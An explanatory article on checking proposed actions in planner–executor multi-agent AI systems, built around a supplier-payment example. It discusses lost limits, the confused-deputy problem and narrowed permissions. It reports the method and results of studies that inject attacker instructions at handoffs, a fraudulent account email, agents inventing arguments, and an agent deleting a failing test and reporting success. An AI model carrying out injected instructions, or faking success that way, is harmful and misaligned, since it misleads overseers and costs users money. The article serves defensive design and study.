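# Checking proposed actions when AI agents hand work from planner to executor

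## The three roles and what passes between them

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that work on a task together and pass results to one another. One way to divide the work is into three roles. A researcher reads sources (web pages, mail, databases) and reports what it finds. A planner, sometimes called an orchestrator, turns the user's request and those findings into proposed actions. An executor carries out the actions with real permissions, such as a bank login or the right to delete files. A handoff is when one role's output becomes another role's input. At a handoff, a fact can change, a limit can be lost, or an unauthorised instruction can get in, and within seconds the executor can act on the error by making a payment, deleting a file or sending a message. Checking proposed actions means catching such errors before the executor acts on them.

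The agents run on large language models, programs that take in and produce text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model plus software that runs a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. The software turns the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into text.

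The executor acts through tools, which are functions such as "search the mailbox" or "make a transfer". A tool call names the function and supplies its arguments, the values the function needs. For a transfer, these might be the payee, account number, amount and currency. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) writes a tool call as a triple, (a, t, args), meaning that agent a invokes tool t with arguments args. It also writes a message between agents as a triple, (a₁, a₂, msg). A message only changes the information the next agent works from, but an error in it can lead to a harmful tool call, such as a transfer to the wrong account.

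Suppose a user at a small firm types "pay Harbour Print's overdue invoices, up to 5,000 euros in total". The researcher searches the firm's mail and reports an invoice for 4,200 euros and a message giving a new bank account for Harbour Print. The planner then writes a proposal to transfer 4,200 euros to Harbour Print at the new account. A proposal is an action, with its target and arguments, that has not yet run. The executor, which holds the bank credential, makes the transfer, although nobody has asked who sent the message about the new account. The bank's confirmation goes back to the planner, which either plans another step or tells the user that the job is done.

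What executors return also matters, because the planner may act on it. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes an office agent, Leni, whose executors return a value, a citation, a confidence flag and an error class instead of raw text. The planner compares each result with the original task before it commits to the next step. The paper reports that on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, the planner revised its plan on about 38% of tasks, mostly because a source had failed. In a system like this, looking something up is another step for an executor, so the three roles are best understood as jobs that may or may not belong to three separate programs.

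### Plan-then-execute

Plan-then-execute is the design that most clearly separates planning from execution. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a planner that takes the user's objective and writes a complete plan before anything runs. The plan might be a numbered list, a file with named fields, or a graph in which some steps wait for others. The executor then receives one step at a time and makes the tool calls that step requires. The executor can be a smaller model, an agent with its own loop, or ordinary code with no model in it. The main alternative is ReAct (short for "reason and act"), in which a single agent picks each step after seeing the result of the last one.

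One variant puts a verifier between planner and executor. A person, a second model or a rule-based program inspects the plan before the executor starts, and a refiner, often the planner itself, repairs whatever the verifier flags. The verifier is then a gate, which is a check that a proposal must pass before it runs. Del Rosario and colleagues want an automated verifier to use a different prompt, persona or model from the planner's, so that it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes.

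Some verifiers check an executor's output only after it has finished. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriMAP, in which the planner writes pass criteria for each subtask and the verifier applies them to the executor's output. If the output fails, the executor tries again, up to three attempts by default, and then the planner writes a new plan. This suits maths problems and sandboxed code, where a failed attempt does little harm. It would not suit a bank transfer, because the money would have moved before the check.

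The most obvious reason to separate the roles is cost. The expensive model runs only once or a few times per task, and cheaper models or plain code do the rest. In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 as planner with the much smaller GPT-4o-mini as executor. Separation also gives the executor less to keep track of, because it handles one small step at a time.

An agent that reads web pages and mail is safer with few permissions, because strangers wrote that text and some of it may be a prompt injection, meaning words in a document that an agent mistakes for an instruction. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a "quarantined" model that reads the untrusted text and returns only data in a strict format, so that the planner never receives the raw page. The planner may need no tools. The executor gets only the tool that the current step requires, so it can't send an email while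 it is adding up a bill.

In its strict form, plan-then-execute also fixes the list of steps before any agent opens untrusted text, so a hidden instruction cannot add a step. This does not protect the data used in those steps. For example, a locked plan for Harbour Print might be to find the overdue invoices, look up the supplier's account, and pay. A fraudulent message about a new account can't add a fourth step, but it can supply the account number used in the third. The researcher–planner–executor chain gives less protection because the planner works from the researcher's findings, so bad findings can shape the steps as well as the values.

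Splitting a task can also make the results worse. Xu and colleagues compared a plain planner-and-executor system, with no verification, against single agents. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 90.0% working alone and 57.2% as the executor under a GPT-4.1 planner. With VeriMAP's checks and retries, the pair reached 93.6%. The models are now old, and the comparison doesn't isolate the handoff as the cause, since the planner may have split problems that didn't need splitting. But something lost in the handoff seems likely to be part of the explanation.

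It is hard to say how many organisations run such chains. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and concluded that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare. Coding tools were an exception, since a lead agent in these tools already starts worker agents and gives each a piece of the job.

### What a handoff message carries

The planner's message to the executor can carry five kinds of content.

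| Content | In the Harbour Print task |
|---|---|
| Goal | Settle what the firm owes Harbour Print and is late in paying |
| Limits | Overdue invoices only; no more than 5,000 euros in total |
| Facts | There is an unpaid invoice for 4,200 euros; the supplier has a new account |
| Arguments | Payee, account number, amount, currency |
| Implied permission | The message came from the planner, so presumably somebody wants this payment made |

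The transfer tool needs only the arguments. If a planner leaves out everything else, the payment will still go through, so nobody notices the omission.

The executor often has only this message to work from. Xu and colleagues deliberately withhold the overall task from their executors to keep each job small. An executor in that position that receives "transfer 4,200 euros to this account" cannot tell whether the user set a limit. If the researcher later finds a second overdue invoice, for 1,300 euros, each transfer is under the 5,000-euro limit, but together they come to 5,500. An executor that receives one step at a time, without the limit or the running total, cannot catch this.

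Some narrow customer-facing systems avoid the problem by having a routing agent give the specialist agent the whole original context. Reid and colleagues describe such systems and see little room for miscommunication in them. However, the full context may include the untrusted text that separating the agents was meant to keep away from the one with the permissions.

When a message leaves something out, the receiving agent tends to fill the gap. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot forwards an accurate one-line summary that omits the departure airport and the cabin class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the chatbot had filed a form with named fields, the empty ones would have made the booking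 agent stop and ask. Forms work well for missing information, but in the Harbour Print proposal the account field is filled in, in the right format, with a number from an unexplained message.

Implied permission is the least visible of the five because it usually isn't written down. Reid and colleagues list it among their risk factors, since agents tend to assume that somebody has approved the requests they receive from other agents. An executor that acts on this assumption can become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a component led to use its own legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them.

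Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, distinguish between delivering a message, authorising an action and executing it, which the assumption treats as the same thing. Their example is a $100 expense claim that nobody has approved, according to the authoritative record. One agent may pass along a signed statement that the claim is approved, though it has no right to sign one itself. The executor may request the payment, and the payment tool may or may not accept the signatures. None of these events implies the next. Even a valid approval can be false, because a signature establishes who vouched for a claim, not whether the claim is true.

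### Unreviewed intent, wrong arguments, inherited errors

Three things can go wrong on the way from request to transfer.

An action has unreviewed intent when nobody with the authority to decide has asked for it or looked at it. The planner reads the message about the new account and adds a step that replaces Harbour Print's bank details in the firm's records for all future payments. That change might be sensible, but the user asked only for some invoices to be paid.

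In a wrong-arguments error, the planner proposes the right action with an incorrect value. For example, it proposes 2,400 euros instead of 4,200, or uses the account number of the next supplier on the list.

Inherited errors start earlier in the chain. Suppose the firm settled the invoice by card last month and the researcher missed it. The planner reasons correctly from the researcher's finding, the executor transfers exactly what the planner proposed, and Harbour Print is paid twice. Comparing each agent's output with its input would reveal nothing wrong. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* describes the same pattern in longer tasks, where a value misread at step two leads to a wrong filter at step three and a wrong answer at step six.

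*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) examined chains of a planner, an executor and a critic, and traced the vast majority of unrecoverable failures to a flawed plan in the first step. The critic at the end of the chain did not reliably correct for a flawed plan. GPT-4o, the weakest planner in the comparison, introduced an error in 28.62% of cases on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, and in 40.49% on the harder AgiEval. Newer models would presumably do better, so these rates matter less than where in the chain the errors occur.

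The categories overlap. If the message about the new account is fraudulent, the planner inherits the error from the researcher's report, and the error reaches the bank as a wrong argument.

### Separation of duties

Accountants addressed this problem long before AI agents existed by separating duties, so that one person prepares a payment and another releases it. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) gives the example of a cheque. A clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a second clerk issues the cheque, so fraud requires all three to collude. The rule applies to each voucher separately. A clerk named Tom may prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others, but the system stops him from issuing a cheque on a voucher he prepared.

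Adding an agent does not by itself add anyone whose consent is necessary, so a planner that proposes and an executor that pays can look more like the two clerks than they are. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority replication from authority separation. If a case handler at a bank can pay compensation directly and a second agent is given the same access, each can pay alone, which is replication. Under separation, the case handler can only request a payment, and a payment reviewer must approve it. When Chen and colleagues measured OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the child agents that its main assistant started had as much authority as the assistant itself.

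An executor that runs every proposal it receives falls short in another way, because the payment still depends on a single decision even though two components take part in it.

Even a real second decision is worth less if it depends on the first. Zhu and colleagues define an "authority cut" as the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to get a valid approval for a false claim. If any two of three signers can approve, that number is two, but only if the signers control their credentials independently. Two agents that share a login count as one. Shared models raise a similar worry. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and others, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Human clerks can also share a misconception, though presumably less often.

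By 1990, people already disagreed about how separation of duties should work when programs make the decisions. Sandhu wanted separate programs to prepare, approve and issue a cheque, and a rule that no single programmer could modify all three. Others argued that one program could do all three steps, provided that its programmer did not also use it in production. For agents, the equivalent questions would be who writes the planner's prompt, who writes the executor's, and who can change the check between them. If one engineer writes both prompts and can change the check, and both agents run on the same model and start from the same finding about Harbour Print's account, the executor is unlikely to object to what the planner proposed.

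## Finding where facts, limits and arguments change between roles

When a payment to Harbour Print goes wrong, the bank's record shows only the transfer that the executor made. The mistake may have occurred several messages earlier. To find it, someone has to check each handoff in turn, comparing the information the sender had, the message it sent, and how the receiver interpreted that message.

The relevant text in the sender's input shows what information it had at that moment, and the message shows exactly what it passed on. What the receiver understood is harder to establish because nobody can read that directly from a language model. The best available evidence is the receiver's next output. If the planner gets a report on two invoices and proposes paying only one, for practical purposes it understood only one. The system can also make the receiver restate the task before acting, although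 a model can restate a task correctly and then do something different.

### Two traces of the Harbour Print payment

The user's request is again "pay Harbour Print's overdue invoices, up to 5,000 euros in total". This time, the researcher finds two invoices, for 4,200 and 1,300 euros. Partway through the task, the planner condenses its notes into a summary and works from that summary afterwards.

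| Handoff | Sender knew | Sender sent | Receiver understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to planner | Pay overdue invoices, at most 5,000 euros in total | The same | The same |
| Planner to researcher | The request, with its limit | "Find Harbour Print's overdue invoices" | Find the invoices |
| Researcher to planner | Invoices for 4,200 and 1,300 euros | Both invoices, with amounts | 5,500 euros is overdue |
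| Planner to its own summary | Both invoices and the limit | "Settle Harbour Print's two overdue invoices" | Pay both in full |
| Planner to executor | Both invoices, no limit | Transfer 4,200; transfer 1,300 | Make both transfers |

The last row contains no error, since the executor made exactly the transfers it was given. The planner left the limit out of the summary one row earlier. Someone who looked only at the executor might rewrite the executor's prompt, and the planner could then leave the limit out of the next summary too.

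The planner also left the limit out of its message to the researcher, which did no harm because the researcher doesn't pay anyone. A difference between two columns is an error only if a later role needs the missing information.

For the second trace, suppose the firm's supplier list has Harbour Print on one line and Harbour Paint on the next. The researcher reports both lines correctly, but the planner then proposes a transfer to Harbour Print with Harbour Paint's account number. Since the researcher's message was correct, the change happened when the planner read it. The number has the right format and belongs to a real supplier, so the executor has no reason to stop.

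These two errors need different repairs. If the sender had the limit and left it out, the designer can require the message to include it. If the sender passed on the right number and the receiver mixed it up, the designer can have a program copy the number from the supplier record, so that no model retypes it. Sometimes all the columns agree and the payment is still wrong, for example because the account number came from a fraudster's email. The trace then has to go back past the researcher's report to the email.

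All of this requires the system to save the messages between agents and each agent's input. A log of final answers would contain only "both invoices paid".

### How often the handoff is at fault

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read failed runs on a larger scale in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected traces (complete logs of runs) from seven open-source multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. The average trace was over 15,000 lines long.

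The annotators started without a list of categories. They labelled each problem in more than 150 traces from five of the systems, comparing new labels with old ones until further traces stopped turning up new kinds of failure. Three annotators then used the draft definitions to label five traces independently. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They split, merged and rewrote the definitions, and after three rounds and 15 traces they reached 0.88. OpenAI's o1 model, applying the finished definitions, agreed with the human labels with a kappa of 0.77.

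The result is MAST, a list of 14 failure modes in three categories.

| Category | Share of failures | Some of its failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.77% | Disobeying the task or the role; losing the conversation history |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 36.94% | Not asking for clarification; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input |
| Task verification | 21.30% | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or incorrectly |

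The categories don't separate handoff failures from other failures, so 36.94% isn't the share that happen at handoffs. For example, if the planner loses the 5,000-euro limit from its history, that could count as a specification issue. An overview diagram in the same version of the paper gives a different split, of roughly 37%, 31% and 31%, so the decimals deserve little weight. All these figures are shares of the failures that annotators found, and they don't measure how many handoffs go wrong.

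The systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3 models, mostly on programming and maths tasks. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models will not be enough, because many of the failures come from how the systems divide and coordinate work. They tried improving role descriptions and changing system structure, which brought some gains, including 15.6% for ChatDev, which simulates a software company, but the systems remained unreliable. Their conjecture is harder to assess because it concerns models that did not exist at the time.

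Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower unit, the single message from one agent to another. Their annotators reviewed 824 execution logs and sorted the handoff errors into four types. The annotators again agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84 on a version of the measure for larger groups.

| Error type | Share | What it would look like for Harbour Print |
|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption: a wrong or malformed value that later agents treat as true | 36.8% | The report gives 2,400 euros instead of 4,200 |
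| Data gap: a missing detail | 29.1% | The summary omits the 5,000-euro limit |
| Referential drift: one name, two things | 27.3% | "The supplier" is Harbour Print to the researcher and Harbour Paint to the planner |
| Capability gap: work sent to an unsuitable role | 6.8% | The planner asks the researcher to rule on a disputed invoice |

The mix of error types depends on the tasks. In the benchmarks Lin and colleagues used later in the same paper, data gaps were the most common type, at 36.8%, and referential drift fell to 20.7%. But in both sets most errors were missing details or wrong values, and comparing messages can catch either if someone knows what the message should have contained.

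### Limits that lose their force

A limit can also be passed on in a form that no longer restricts the agent. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this constraint drift. In their example, a coding agent starts with the instruction "do not delete outside auth", where auth is the folder that holds the login code. After some summarising, the instruction becomes "clean up irrelevant files", which drops the boundary and turns a ban on deleting into a request to delete.

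They define a constraint as having "operational force" when it meets four conditions. For the 5,000-euro limit, these would be:

- The limit is available when the executor is about to pay.
- The permission to pay carries the limit with it.
- Something can compare the limit with what the transfer would do, which here means adding up the transfers so far.
- Afterwards, the records show which limit applied and why the payment was allowable under it.

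This is stricter than checking whether the limit appears anywhere in the conversation, because the planner could quote the limit accurately in its final message to the user, after the executor has paid 5,500 euros.

Li and colleagues list five places where a constraint can weaken. In memory, a summary rewords it. In delegation, permission to read a file becomes permission to edit it. In communication, an agent puts a secret into an internal message or a tool's arguments. In record-keeping, the log records that an agent deleted a file but not who authorised the deletion. Under pressure to finish the task, an agent drops a constraint that prevents it from finishing, for instance by deleting a failing test and reporting success.

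This last case differs from forgetting because an agent that deletes a failing test may still have the rule against it in its input. Repeating the rule in every message would help if the problem were a bad summary, but it might not stop an agent that already has the rule.

The paper argues for a position, and the list comes from reasoning about how such systems pass information around, not from counting failures. The list is useful for deciding where to look in a trace, but it doesn't show how often a spending limit goes missing.

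### Arguments that nobody supplied

Some wrong values have no earlier version to compare with because an agent made them up. Anthropic has logged cases of this in coding sessions. In one, a user asked the agent to "cancel my job" without identifying the job. In another, a user asked it to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a shared body of code. The user didn't specify which branches counted as old, or whether to include the copies colleagues use as well as local ones. In each case, the agent inferred the missing argument or scope itself.

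These cases show that agents fill such gaps with real commands. However, they come from coding sessions, where the gap may have been between a user and a single agent rather than in a handoff between roles.

Still, a handoff seems likely to make guessing worse. An agent that talks to the user can ask which job they mean. An executor that receives "cancel the user's job" from a planner may have no way to reach the user, and the cancellation tool requires a job number. The executor's model may guess one, and the guess then looks the same as a number the user typed.

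In a trace, an invented argument shows up as a value in the "sent" column that nothing in the "knew" column supports. For "cancel my job", the agent may have taken a real job number from a list of running jobs, but nothing it was given identified that job as the user's. A reviewer who checks only whether the number appears in the input would miss this.

### Asking a question at the handoff

Lin and colleagues built AgentAsk, a program meant to catch errors before the receiving agent acts on them. It reads each message between agents, along with the recent context, and either passes the message on or first sends a short question to whichever of the two agents it selects. The rest of the system is unchanged.

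AgentAsk runs on a small model, Qwen-3-4B. The model first learned to imitate a stronger model's decisions about when and what to ask. It was then trained to ask sparingly through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. It gained a point when one question resolved the problem, lost a point when it had to ask again, and received a penalty for asking too often. It also earned a reward if the whole system got the right answer.

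The researchers added AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems and tested them on five benchmarks of maths, general knowledge and programming. Average accuracy rose by 3.29 to 3.45 percentage points when a small model asked the questions, and by 4.40 to 4.69 points when GPT-5 asked them. The gain of up to 4.69% reported in the paper's summary is the GPT-5 result.

The small model added much less running time and cost than GPT-5. On grade-school maths problems in one of the four systems, AgentAsk added 8% to the running time and 4.9% to the cost, while GPT-5 added 29% and 34%. The summary also gives AgentAsk's overhead as below 10%, which was usually true, but in one case in the detailed results it added 19% to the running time.

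AgentAsk treated one question as enough for 82.5% of data gaps and 75.4% of corrupted values, but for only 58.3% of referential drift and 49.5% of capability gaps. This doesn't guarantee that the answers were true.

That caveat matters for Harbour Print. If the summary has dropped the limit, asking "is there a maximum for the total?" could well recover it, because the user's original request still exists. If the planner has confused two suppliers, AgentAsk would first have to flag a valid account number as suspicious. And if a fraudulent email supplied the new account, the researcher would confidently confirm the number when asked, because the email is the only source it has. In the benchmarks, agents might make mistakes, but nobody deliberately gave them false information, and a wrong answer only lowered a score, whereas a mistake here could lose 4,200 euros.

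### Which role's errors do most damage

When time to read traces is limited, it helps to know where errors do the most harm. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on planner–executor systems. The planner can inspect the state of the environment but can't use the action tools. It writes a plan with tool names and arguments, and the executor carries out the steps in order. The planner can then inspect the state again and write a new plan.

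The benchmark has 84 user tasks: 14 in banking, 17 in the messaging service Slack, 20 in travel and 33 in office mail and calendars. A program checks whether each task ended in the right state, for example whether a bill went to the right recipient for the right amount. The tasks come from AgentDojo, an older benchmark for agents under attack. Dong and colleagues revised them and removed some that never succeeded, which raises the success rates a little.

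They tried 23 pairings of planner and executor models, five times each. The clearest comparisons use the same two models and swap their jobs.

| Models | First plans, second executes | Second plans, first executes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | 71.78% | 48.68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.84% | 33.81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 75.00% | 78.14% |

Using the weaker GPT model as the planner lowered the score by 23 points. A good executor couldn't make up for a bad plan, and GPT-5-nano as planner scored higher with a second GPT-5-nano as executor (57.70%) than with the stronger GPT-5-mini. From this and similar results, the paper concludes that a weak planner hurts performance more than a weak executor does.

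The conclusion holds for GPT and, by a smaller margin, for Gemini. For DeepSeek, the difference is about the size of the variation between runs. Among the Claude models, the executor seems to have mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4 in both roles completed 84.90% of tasks. Replacing the executor with the older Sonnet 3.7 lowered the score by 5.6 points, and then replacing the planner too lowered it by only another 1.9. With Sonnet 4 as executor, the larger Opus 4.1 scored lower as planner (80.55%) than Sonnet 4 did. Perhaps the planner matters most when it is weak enough to get plans badly wrong, and none of the Claude planners was that weak.

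#### Memory

Dong and colleagues also varied the history each agent had from earlier in the same task. The two agents had separate histories, they shared one, only the planner had one, or neither did. These tests allowed more rounds of planning and execution than the main ones, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

With GPT-5 as planner and GPT-5-mini as executor, the system completed 69.54% of tasks when neither had memory. Giving the planner a history raised that to 86.62%, and giving the executor one too made no further difference. The paper generalises from this that executors don't need memory.

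The Gemini results don't fit this pattern. With Gemini 2.5 Pro planning for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system completed 27.26% of tasks with no memory, 57.51% with memory for the planner only, 67.59% with separate histories, and 79.57% with a shared history, which is 22 points above planner-only memory. The planner may have left things out of its instructions that the executor could recover from the shared history, though Dong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

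#### Corrupted messages

To see what an attacker could do from inside the system, the researchers inserted harmful instructions at three points: the planner's initial input, the planner's message to the executor, and the executor's report back to the planner. They paired each of the 84 user tasks with ten harmful actions, such as setting up recurring payments to an attacker, which gave 840 combinations. They ran these three times on one GPT pair (GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano) and on Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles. The figures are the share of attempts in which the system carried out the harmful action.

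| Corrupted message | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's initial input | 82.03% | 88.62% |
| Planner to executor | 60.56% | 85.40% |
| Executor back to planner | 76.10% | 77.92% |

Corrupting the planner's input did the most damage for both GPT and Gemini. For GPT, corrupting the executor's report came second, plausibly because the planner reads that report and may plan around it. For Gemini, corrupting the executor's input came second, only about three points behind the planner's input, and corrupting the executor's report came third.

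When the goal was to leak private data, corrupting the planner's input succeeded 72.73% of the time with GPT, compared with 57.44% and 52.88% at the other two points. Corrupting the planner's input also succeeded most often with Gemini, at 78.52%.

A separate test corrupted the agents' system prompts, the standing instructions that define their roles. With GPT, corrupting the planner's prompt led to the harmful action in 84.41% of attempts, compared with 70.90% when the executor's prompt was corrupted. With Gemini, the rates were nearly identical, at 85.20% for the planner and 85.18% for the executor, but for private data corrupting the planner's prompt was again more damaging, at 76.76% compared with 63.24%.

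Most of the attacks worked even without access to the inside of the system. Dong and colleagues gave the system 120 malicious requests as if they came from the user. It carried out 81% to 93% of the harmful actions, depending on the models, and 69% to 80.5% of the requests for private data. Requests designed to waste time and computing power succeeded 73% to 100% of the time. The paper reports that model pairs that did better on ordinary tasks were also easier to misuse, but this is weak evidence at best because it tested only three pairs per model family.

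The experiments had no gate between planner and executor, so they measure what happens when only the models' own judgement can block an attack. They also tested deliberate instructions, which may spread differently from an omitted limit or a miscopied number. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well refuse more of these instructions, so the absolute rates are probably out of date. It still makes sense to start with what the planner read and continue checking from there, because corrupting a message in even the least damaging place produced the attacker's result more than half the time.

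### How small losses add up

People often explain the unreliability of long chains with a simple formula. Let e be the chance that a given fact or limit is lost or altered at one handoff. The chance that it gets through one handoff intact is 1 − e, and the chance that it gets through k of them is (1 − e)^k. So the chance of at least one loss is

1 − (1 − e)^k

If e is 3%, the chance of a loss is 14.1% after five handoffs and 26.3% after ten. The 3% is only an illustration. None of the studies above measured such a rate for limits or account numbers.

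The same arithmetic applies to the items within a single message. If a message carries five items and each independently has a 3% chance of going wrong, 14.1% of messages will contain at least one error after one handoff.

The formula assumes that losses at different handoffs are independent, so surviving the first handoff doesn't change a limit's chance of surviving the second. That is doubtful when the same model, with the same tendencies, writes every summary. Suppose that 90% of limits never get lost, while the other 10% are awkwardly worded and have a 30% chance of being lost at each handoff. The average loss at the first handoff is still 3%. After ten handoffs, 9.7% of limits have been lost, compared with the 26.3% the formula predicts, but an awkwardly worded limit has a 97% chance of being lost. A team that tests only with simple requests would not see these losses.

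Errors can also lead to more errors, as when a wrong account number causes the planner to update the supplier's record. This makes the damage worse but doesn't change the formula's result, which is only the chance of at least one loss. However, if summaries get less reliable as the task gets longer, a 3% rate measured at the start will be too low, and so will the formula's result.

The formula also leaves out correction. A planner may reread the user's request, or a check may catch the wrong number. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) includes this in a model of agents that work on separate subtasks while a central hub catches some share, d, of their errors. If the hub also repairs whatever it catches, an error gets through with probability e(1 − d), and the formula becomes

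1 − (1 − e(1 − d))^k

If e is 3% and the hub catches half of all errors, the chance of a loss over ten handoffs falls from 26.3% to 14.0%. If it catches three quarters, the chance falls to 7.3%. These figures assume that the hub catches every kind of error equally well. A hub that compares amounts perfectly but never checks suppliers' names could catch half of all errors on average and still miss every mix-up between Harbour Print and Harbour Paint. More detailed models of error propagation exist, but they need measured rates.

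The formula gives the chance that a piece of information fails to arrive intact, but the loss causes harm only if that information would have changed the action. For example, if the only overdue invoice is for 4,200 euros, dropping the 5,000-euro limit does not affect the payment.

### What "17.2 times" measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a large evaluation by researchers at Google and MIT, seems at first to show much worse compounding than this. It reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and that a central orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. The study covers 180 configurations (nine models in five system designs on four benchmarks), and an expanded version adds two benchmarks, for a total of 260. Every design had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget, so that a team of agents couldn't score better simply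 by doing more work.

Averaged over the tasks, a single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time and independent agents 37.0%, so the independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often. The 17.2 figure therefore can't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a system that failed at everything would have fewer than twice as many failures.

Kim and colleagues define two ratios. The task-level ratio compares failure rates in the way just described and is about 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level ratio, which produced the 17.2 and 4.4 figures, measures how much extra computation comes from failures of coordination between agents. They estimate it from the tokens (the small units of text that models process) in the logs of each run. The paper's introduction makes this easy to miss because it describes individual mistakes that "cascade to the final output".

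*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* already repeats this confusion. It quotes 17.2 and 4.4 alongside its own theorem about the ratio of failure probabilities. Under that theorem, the ratio for independent agents can't exceed the number of agents, and Kim and colleagues used at most four.

The "independent" design also differs from a chain of researcher, planner and executor because its agents work in parallel and never exchange messages, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. The orchestrator design is closer to such a chain. Designs in which agents talked to one another fell between these two, at 5.1 with an orchestrator and 7.8 without. But when the researchers accounted for other features of the systems, such as how much they accomplished for the effort spent, the trace-level ratio no longer helped predict which systems performed well.

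The task results are more informative about handoffs. On financial analysis, success rose from 34.9% with a single agent to 63.1% with the orchestrator design. The orchestrator made almost no difference on web research and did worse than a single agent on the other four benchmarks. The largest drop was on PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft planning tasks, where success fell from 56.8% to 28.2%.

The logs contain a possible explanation. In the finance tasks, separate agents could look into regulation, company filings and operations at the same time, and the orchestrator combined what they found. In PlanCraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item in three turns. The orchestrated system assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see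 the inventory.

So the number of handoffs, k in the formula, is partly a design choice. In the Harbour Print chain, the handoff from researcher to planner is useful because it can keep strangers' emails away from the agent with the bank credential. An extra agent that only reworded the plan before passing it to the executor would add another point where the 5,000-euro limit could be lost.

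## Limiting the permissions that travel with a proposal

A fraudulent account number costs the firm money only if the executor has permission to pay that account. In the Harbour Print task, the executor holds the firm's bank credential, which works for any payee and any amount up to the balance, much more than the user asked for. If the executor's permission covered only what the user asked for, many bad proposals would fail even when nobody noticed they were bad.

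### The confused deputy

Operating systems had this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, collected statistics on how customers used the programming language and wrote them to a file in a system directory. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

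Customers could tell the compiler where to write optional debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. The licence was for saving statistics, and the customer's permissions were for saving the customer's output. When the compiler asked to open a file, it could not specify which authority it was using. Checking file names would not have fixed this, because customers sometimes had good reasons to write to other directories, and the list of sensitive files kept changing. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

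Hardy's preferred fix was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A customer with no access to the billing records could not give the compiler a capability for them.

### From the inbox to the bank

Suppose the email about Harbour Print's new account came from a fraudster, who has no access to the firm's bank account. The researcher passes the new account number to the planner, which passes it to the executor. The executor then submits the transfer with the firm's credential, which the bank accepts as valid. The fraudster receives 4,200 euros, even though every component used only permissions it legitimately holds.

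The executor is in the same position as the compiler. The user's request authorizes it to pay certain invoices up to a limit, and the credential authorizes it to pay anyone. Nothing in the transfer shows which authority the executor is using.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in their review of the field, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, that a valid credential doesn't prove that the right person authorised a particular action. They recommend separately tracking who passed authority to whom and where the content came from. For Harbour Print, authority passes properly from the user to the planner to the executor, but the account number comes from a stranger's email. A check that followed only the authority would miss that.

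The wording of an instruction doesn't show whether it is legitimate. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to delete a file, which is routine when it serves the user's clean-up task and an attack when an outsider has planted it. The missing check, which they call "source authorization", is whether the instructions an agent follows come from authenticated sources. Applying it perfectly would require identifying which inputs led the model to propose an action. Siu and colleagues treat this as a theoretical ideal, since nobody can reliably determine it from a neural network. Limiting permissions works without that information.

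### Why an upstream message looks authorised

Developers usually give a language model its input in parts, such as standing instructions, a user's message and tool results. When one agent hands work to another, the software often puts the sender's message where the user's message would go. Reid and colleagues point out that training generally doesn't teach models to question the user's authority. The executor's model therefore tends to treat the planner's message like a request from the user, even if the content came from an email.

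Similarly, *To trust or not to trust* (2025) describes language models as treating every input as context without checking whether it is reliable. This explanation is plausible, though neither source isolates the message's position as the cause. The behaviour itself has better support. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that every model it tested carried out a harmful request from another agent, although newer models may refuse more often.

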